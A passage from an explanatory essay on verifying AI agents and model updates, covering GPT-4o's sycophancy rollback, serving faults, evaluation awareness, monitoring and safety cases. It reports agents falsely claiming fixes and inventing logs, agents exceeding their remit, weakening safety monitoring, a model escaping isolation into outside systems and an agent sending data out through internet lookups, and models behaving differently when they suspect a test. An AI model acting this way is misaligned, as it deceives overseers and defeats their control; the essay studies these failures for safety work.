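| It claimed to have done something without evidence that it had | 86 |
| It produced false evidence, such as an invented log | 53 |

One failure can appear in several rows. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures, about 60%, as high or critical in severity. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up systems. In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a settings file, which stopped the system from starting, and then said it had reversed the change when it hadn't. In another, an agent rented a database far larger than the task needed, and the developer discovered this six months later from a $2,400 bill.

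These numbers can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy function, so the share of severe cases among all failures is probably well below 60%. The false claims still matter for designing checks, because an organisation that accepts an agent's statement that the tests passed has no other evidence that they did. It needs to get the results from the system that ran the tests.

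OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring in the course of routine work.

### Should an agent answer the first alarm?

Software companies keep engineers on call day and night to respond to alarms. Boris Tane, an engineer who has started a company to automate this work, argues that agents can now do most of it. He wants agents to sort the alarms, investigate, and repair what they can. They would call a person only for something genuinely new, and would hand over the evidence they had collected. Hochstein (2026) summarises Tane's argument in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* before replying to it.

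Much of this is sensible. People make mistakes when they are woken in the middle of the night. They are also slow to sort through alarms. When DynamoDB failed in October 2025, Amazon's engineers took 15 minutes to find the alarm that mattered among hundreds, and an agent could read them all at once.

Hochstein expects agents to handle many incidents well, but he worries about the ones they can't handle. An agent may try a repair that makes things worse, then try another, instead of recognising its limits and calling for help as Tane assumes it will. By the time people get involved, they have to understand both the original failure and everything the agent has done since. They may also have to contend with agents that are still making changes. Hochstein adds that people can usually predict what a colleague will do, whereas agents can pursue a goal in ways no human would have considered.

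An example with invented numbers shows how both men could be right. Suppose an engineer takes 30 minutes to fix a typical incident. An agent fixes 90% of incidents in five minutes. In the other 10%, it spends 20 minutes making things worse, and the engineer then needs 90 minutes to fix them. The company's average falls from 30 minutes to 15.5, but one incident in ten now lasts 110 minutes, and an outage that lasts twice as long usually does more than twice the harm.

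The Microsoft 365 outage gives a more concrete reason for caution. Restarting a failed server is an obvious first step, but in that outage the restarted servers received the waiting traffic and failed again. An agent with permission to restart servers could have repeated that mistake faster than an engineer could.

*Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes what happens to the engineers. John Allspaw, who advises companies on learning from incidents, applies a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described. Experienced engineers learn where an AI's diagnoses go wrong and check them against their own knowledge of the system. Newer colleagues, who have had the AI from their first day, never build up that knowledge. The company rewards faster repairs and sets aside no time for checking. Eventually an engineer acts on a confident but wrong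 diagnosis, and people conclude that the engineer should have verified it.

Allspaw describes a similar decline in code review, where people scan more and study less as the volume of AI-written code grows. He constructed these scenarios to show how the pattern might develop, so they aren't evidence that it has. But they are consistent with DORA's survey, in which heavier users of AI reported faster delivery and less stable releases.

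Companies can get much of what Tane offers without accepting all the risk. An agent that can only read logs and measurements can do most of the investigating without making an outage worse. For repairs, engineers can give it a short list of reversible actions, with limits such as one restart per server and no more than 5% of servers in an hour. A separate program can enforce these restrictions. The agent can also call a person when it starts a repair rather than after the repair fails. That would wake more people for problems the agent could have solved alone, which Tane would probably consider a waste. But it would also give newer engineers some of the practice that Allspaw thinks they will lose.

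## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update: verifying changes to AI models

Companies also keep changing the AI models themselves, including the ones that write and review code. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after it passed the company's tests and a trial with users. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas.

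### How GPT-4o came to flatter people

The maker of a chatbot first trains a model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and several reward signals score them for qualities such as accuracy and safety. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

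Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the feedback signal gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer leads by 7.4 to 6.6. Two changes are then proposed, each lowering this share by 8 percentage points. An engineer who tested each change separately would approve both, because at 72% the candid answer still leads by 7.16 to 6.84. Together, the changes lower the share to 64%, and the flattering answer leads by 7.08 to 6.92.

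In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

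### The checks the update passed

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user might attempt | Included no test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it slightly off |

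The trial was an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. OpenAI compared the versions partly by how often people pressed thumbs-up. But it had just trained the model to write answers that earn a thumbs-up, so the new version was likely to do well whether or not its answers were any better. The training and the trial shared the flaw of treating a thumbs-up as a sign of a better answer, much as CrowdStrike's validator shared a mistake with the tool it was checking.

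OpenAI trusted the good test results over its testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call". It doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, so we can't tell how many good releases it would lose by always listening to them. In this case, though, the results didn't really conflict with the testers' doubts, because none of the tests had measured flattery.

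OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick compared with most of the outages in earlier sections, but restoring the old model could not undo what people had done on the new one's advice.

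OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if nobody can measure them exactly. The company added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to its testers' views, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it concluded that it should treat no release as small.

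### When the weights stay the same

An AI model's answers can get worse even if nobody retrains it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how faults in the software that runs its Claude models degraded some answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to one model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Began releasing a fix on 4 September |
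| Wrong setting on one type of processor | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, and obvious errors in code | Reversed it on 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word | Late August | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out | Began reversing it on 4 September |

The third fault affected how Claude chooses words. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word, then picks at random from the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the likeliest word sometimes disappeared, so they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in another program. That fault came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

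Anthropic had released its changes to small groups first and checked them with standard tests, but the tests were too noisy to show the damage. If a model answers 80% of test questions correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, its score falls to about 79.4%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by 1.3 points. To keep the risks of a false alarm and of missing the fault at 5% each, engineers would need to ask each version about 85,000 questions.

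Even that many questions would not reveal requests going to the wrong servers unless the questions took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the live system. The fault also affected some users more than the 0.8% average suggests, because a user whose request went to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar problem. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming agent's system prompt, limiting final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing revealed no harm. After users complained, engineers ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction. Another change that spring, which made the agent forget its earlier reasoning, had passed human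 review, AI review and several kinds of automated test. When Anthropic later showed the faulty code to two of its models, only the newer one found the bug.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that system prompt. This seems right, since one English sentence affected the agent's work as much as a bug in its code might have.

### No exact specification and no separate parts

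The April update broke OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. But this rule is less exact than the bank's payment limit, which a tester can check by trying to send £10,000 and then a penny more. Nobody can say exactly where encouragement becomes flattery, so people have to read samples of answers and judge them, and they may disagree.

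Engineers also cannot confine a change to one part of a model. The bank could run its payment limit as a separate program and keep relying on old evidence about its ledger, but training adjusts weights that affect everything the model does. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code.

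After retraining, a developer therefore has little reason to assume that any old result still holds, but it can easily repeat the old tests. A developer can put a new model through a million conversations in a day or so, while Boeing could never have flown the 737 MAX a million times before certification. This is an advantage only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Models that suspect a test

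Unlike a server, an AI model can detect signs of a test and change its behaviour. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to do something similar. They ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test, and the difference came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. However, the model may have thought a test possible rather than likely, and may have behaved no differently as a result. The figure also needs a comparison with how often the model suspects a test when it is helping real customers. If it does so almost as often, its behaviour in tests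 may still be a good guide to its behaviour in ordinary work.

Anthropic's own figure is lower but more worrying. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model judged how far any suspicion of a test had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that suspicion was judged to have influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figure depends on the tools and the judging model being right. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

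Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave better when told they are being tested. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when an opening line said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

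Models can also behave worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found this in all six models they studied, by comparing the models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results a lot, raising them if the stated purpose was correct and lowering them if it was wrong. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would have behaved well in real use.

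Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real work, its true rate is 8.2%, about six times the measured rate. But if it is just as suspicious in real work, the measured rate is accurate. A developer therefore needs to know how often the model misbehaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, and how often it suspects one in tests and in real work. The published figures for Mythos 5.2 give only part of this information. More testing doesn't solve the problem, because the 3/T bound assumes that the tests resemble real use.

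The obvious remedy is to watch what models do in real use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Developers increasingly use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning and stop anything dangerous. But AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

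### A safety case for a new model

A developer that can't rely on any one test can use a safety case to set out everything it knows and what its conclusion depends on. The main claim of a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The case also needs evidence, an argument that connects the evidence to the claim, and a list of the argument's assumptions. British oil companies have had to write safety cases for their offshore platforms since a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

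Suppose the bank has an AI assistant that makes payments when customers ask, and wants to replace the model inside it. The main claim is that the new version will make fewer than ten wrong payments out of 100,000 each month. The case might look like this, using invented evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't send more than £10,000 a day for one customer | A proof of the separate program that enforces the limit | Every payment goes through that program | The bank adds another way to pay |
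| The assistant prepares a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 requests | No mistakes in 3,000 requests recorded from customers | Future requests will be similar | The model, its instructions or the customers change |
| Customers catch 95% of wrong payments before confirming them | In a trial with the new version, they caught 95 of 100 planted errors | Real errors are no harder to spot | The model or the confirmation screen changes |
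| The bank can restore the old version within an hour | A rehearsal took 40 minutes | The old version still works with the bank's other systems | Any of those systems changes |

The argument multiplies the second and third figures. At most one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment, and customers miss 5% of those, which makes one in 20,000, or five a month. That is below ten, and the payment limit keeps each loss to £10,000 or less. (A fuller case would also allow for the chance that the 95% is too high, since it comes from only 100 errors.)

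Suppose the bank replaces the model again. The evidence about the payment limit still holds, because that program doesn't depend on the model. The bank has to replay the recorded requests and repeat the trial with customers. It might easily forget the trial, but a new model that sounds more confident or agreeable could make customers less careful, even if it made no more mistakes. Boeing made a similar omission when it enlarged MCAS without testing how crews would cope. Writing the assumptions down makes such omissions easier to see, though somebody still has to think of the right assumptions.

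*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to decide whether to release a system, and that regulators use them to check compliance. Most large developers already had company-wide policies for managing risk. A safety case covers one system, and could show how the developer had followed its policy for that system, including the parts that require judgement.

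### What the laboratories now require

OpenAI moved towards safety cases after a serious failure. In July 2026, one of its research models broke out of an isolated test system and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had used its own estimate of the danger to decide how closely to watch, and the estimate was wrong, which is the same problem San Onofre had with its eight questions. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models above a certain level of ability, which uses about 20% more computing.

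In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because it is harder to argue rigorously about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. By then, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before staff could use a model outside research and another before its public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the three stages.

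| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated system with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, company messages and source code | The model's training, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever its users connect it to | The model's training, filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

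Each review examines the safeguards as well as the model, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. One of the tests run before staff can use a model replays records of real programming work. These records should look less like a test to the model than invented tasks do.

An incident in September shows why the reviews have to cover both. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. An argument based only on isolation would have failed, because it would have depended on there being no route out. The monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.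 This removes only part of the delay, because most of the two and a half hours passed after the person had begun checking.

Anthropic tests each major model under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards needed at each level of danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the September models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A safety case should be revised in this way, since new evidence can undermine an old conclusion even if the model has not changed. In 2025 the policy also called for something close to a safety case once models became capable enough at AI research. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from models with the wrong goals and explain how it had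 reduced them to an acceptable level. At Google DeepMind, internal councils had to approve the response when a model reached a warning threshold.

Some developers also let outsiders test their models. METR (2026), a research group, evaluated how far Mythos 5.2 could carry out AI research, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to automate the work fully. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR tested an early snapshot of the model, so its results may not fully apply to the version Anthropic released. Certifying an aircraft involves more outside scrutiny than this, even when the regulator delegates much of the work to Boeing.

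Developers have to decide when a change is big enough to require repeating all this. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its published safety report if further training changes what a model can do or if new connections to other systems increase the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider an update at least every six months. A rule triggered by new abilities or connections might not have covered the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's manner more than its abilities. The rules OpenAI adopted in May 2025 would cover it, but the company set those rules itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks and which OpenAI is now rewriting, an internal group of company leaders recommended safeguards, and senior management could reject the advice.

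### Whether to assure the model or the system around it

Bloomfield and Rushby think developers should assure the whole system around an AI model, rather than try to establish that the model itself is trustworthy, and should design that system to need as little trust in the model as possible. Simpler parts, which engineers can check by conventional means, guard the AI by blocking anything unsafe. In the bank's safety case, the program that enforces the payment limit is such a guard. It is also the only part of the case that didn't need new evidence about the assistant when the model changed, which is a strong practical argument for their approach. Anthropic's serving faults also support it, because tests of the weights alone could not have revealed them.

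They acknowledge that some guards need AI themselves. A self-driving car can't avoid a cyclist it doesn't recognise, and recognising cyclists takes machine learning. For such guards they recommend several different methods and narrowing the conditions in which the system has to work.

A safety case covers a stated setting, and a general-purpose agent has no fixed one. The bank can describe its assistant's use in a page, but the developer that sells the model can't describe what hundreds of millions of people will do with it. The same agent may write code and book flights, using tools its developer has never seen. There is also no simple guard against flattery, because a program that could recognise when praise would harm someone would need to interpret the conversation about as well as the model does, and it might well miss the same cases.

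Dividing the work seems the best answer available. Engine makers obtain separate type certificates for their engines without knowing every route the aircraft will fly, and the aircraft maker then has to show that the engine is safe in its aircraft. A model's developer could likewise publish what it has tested and under which conditions, and the bank could use that in its own case. This works less well for ChatGPT, because OpenAI is both the developer and the operator, and users choose the setting. OpenAI can still put firm limits on particular actions, such as what an agent may buy or delete, but it has to rely mostly on training, testing and monitoring to manage the effects of conversation.

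### The Nimrod and the safety case that missed the fire

A safety case can also give false confidence. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot duct. The danger had built up through changes to the aircraft. Engineers had added to the system of hot ducts years after the aircraft entered service, and in 1982, during the Falklands War, the RAF had fitted equipment for refuelling in the air.

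BAE Systems, the aircraft's maker, had finished its safety case only about a year earlier. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's project team did not look closely enough to notice, and QinetiQ, the company hired as an independent adviser, approved the work without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave thought all three assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe a safety case's conclusion can easily end up treating the work as paperwork.

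He recommended calling the documents "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers rather than reassurance. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk, and written largely by the people who operate the equipment. He also called for a stronger and more independent regulator, and the government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

Nancy Leveson has made a similar criticism of safety cases in general. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she wants them to try to show that it is unsafe. Defenders reply that a good safety case already includes a search for evidence against safety. In other work, Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons the argument might be wrong, and to answer each one.

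AI developers are at particular risk of repeating the mistakes made in the Nimrod's safety case. They release models every few weeks, so they will be tempted to copy the last safety case and update the numbers, and their own models can now write hundreds of pages of plausible argument in minutes. A short case with a list of unanswered doubts would be harder to fake and quicker to check. In April 2025 that list would have included the testers' feeling that the updated GPT-4o was slightly off, and somebody at OpenAI would have had to answer it in writing. That person might simply have cited the user trial, though, and OpenAI's wrong decision to release the update rested on more or less the same reasoning.
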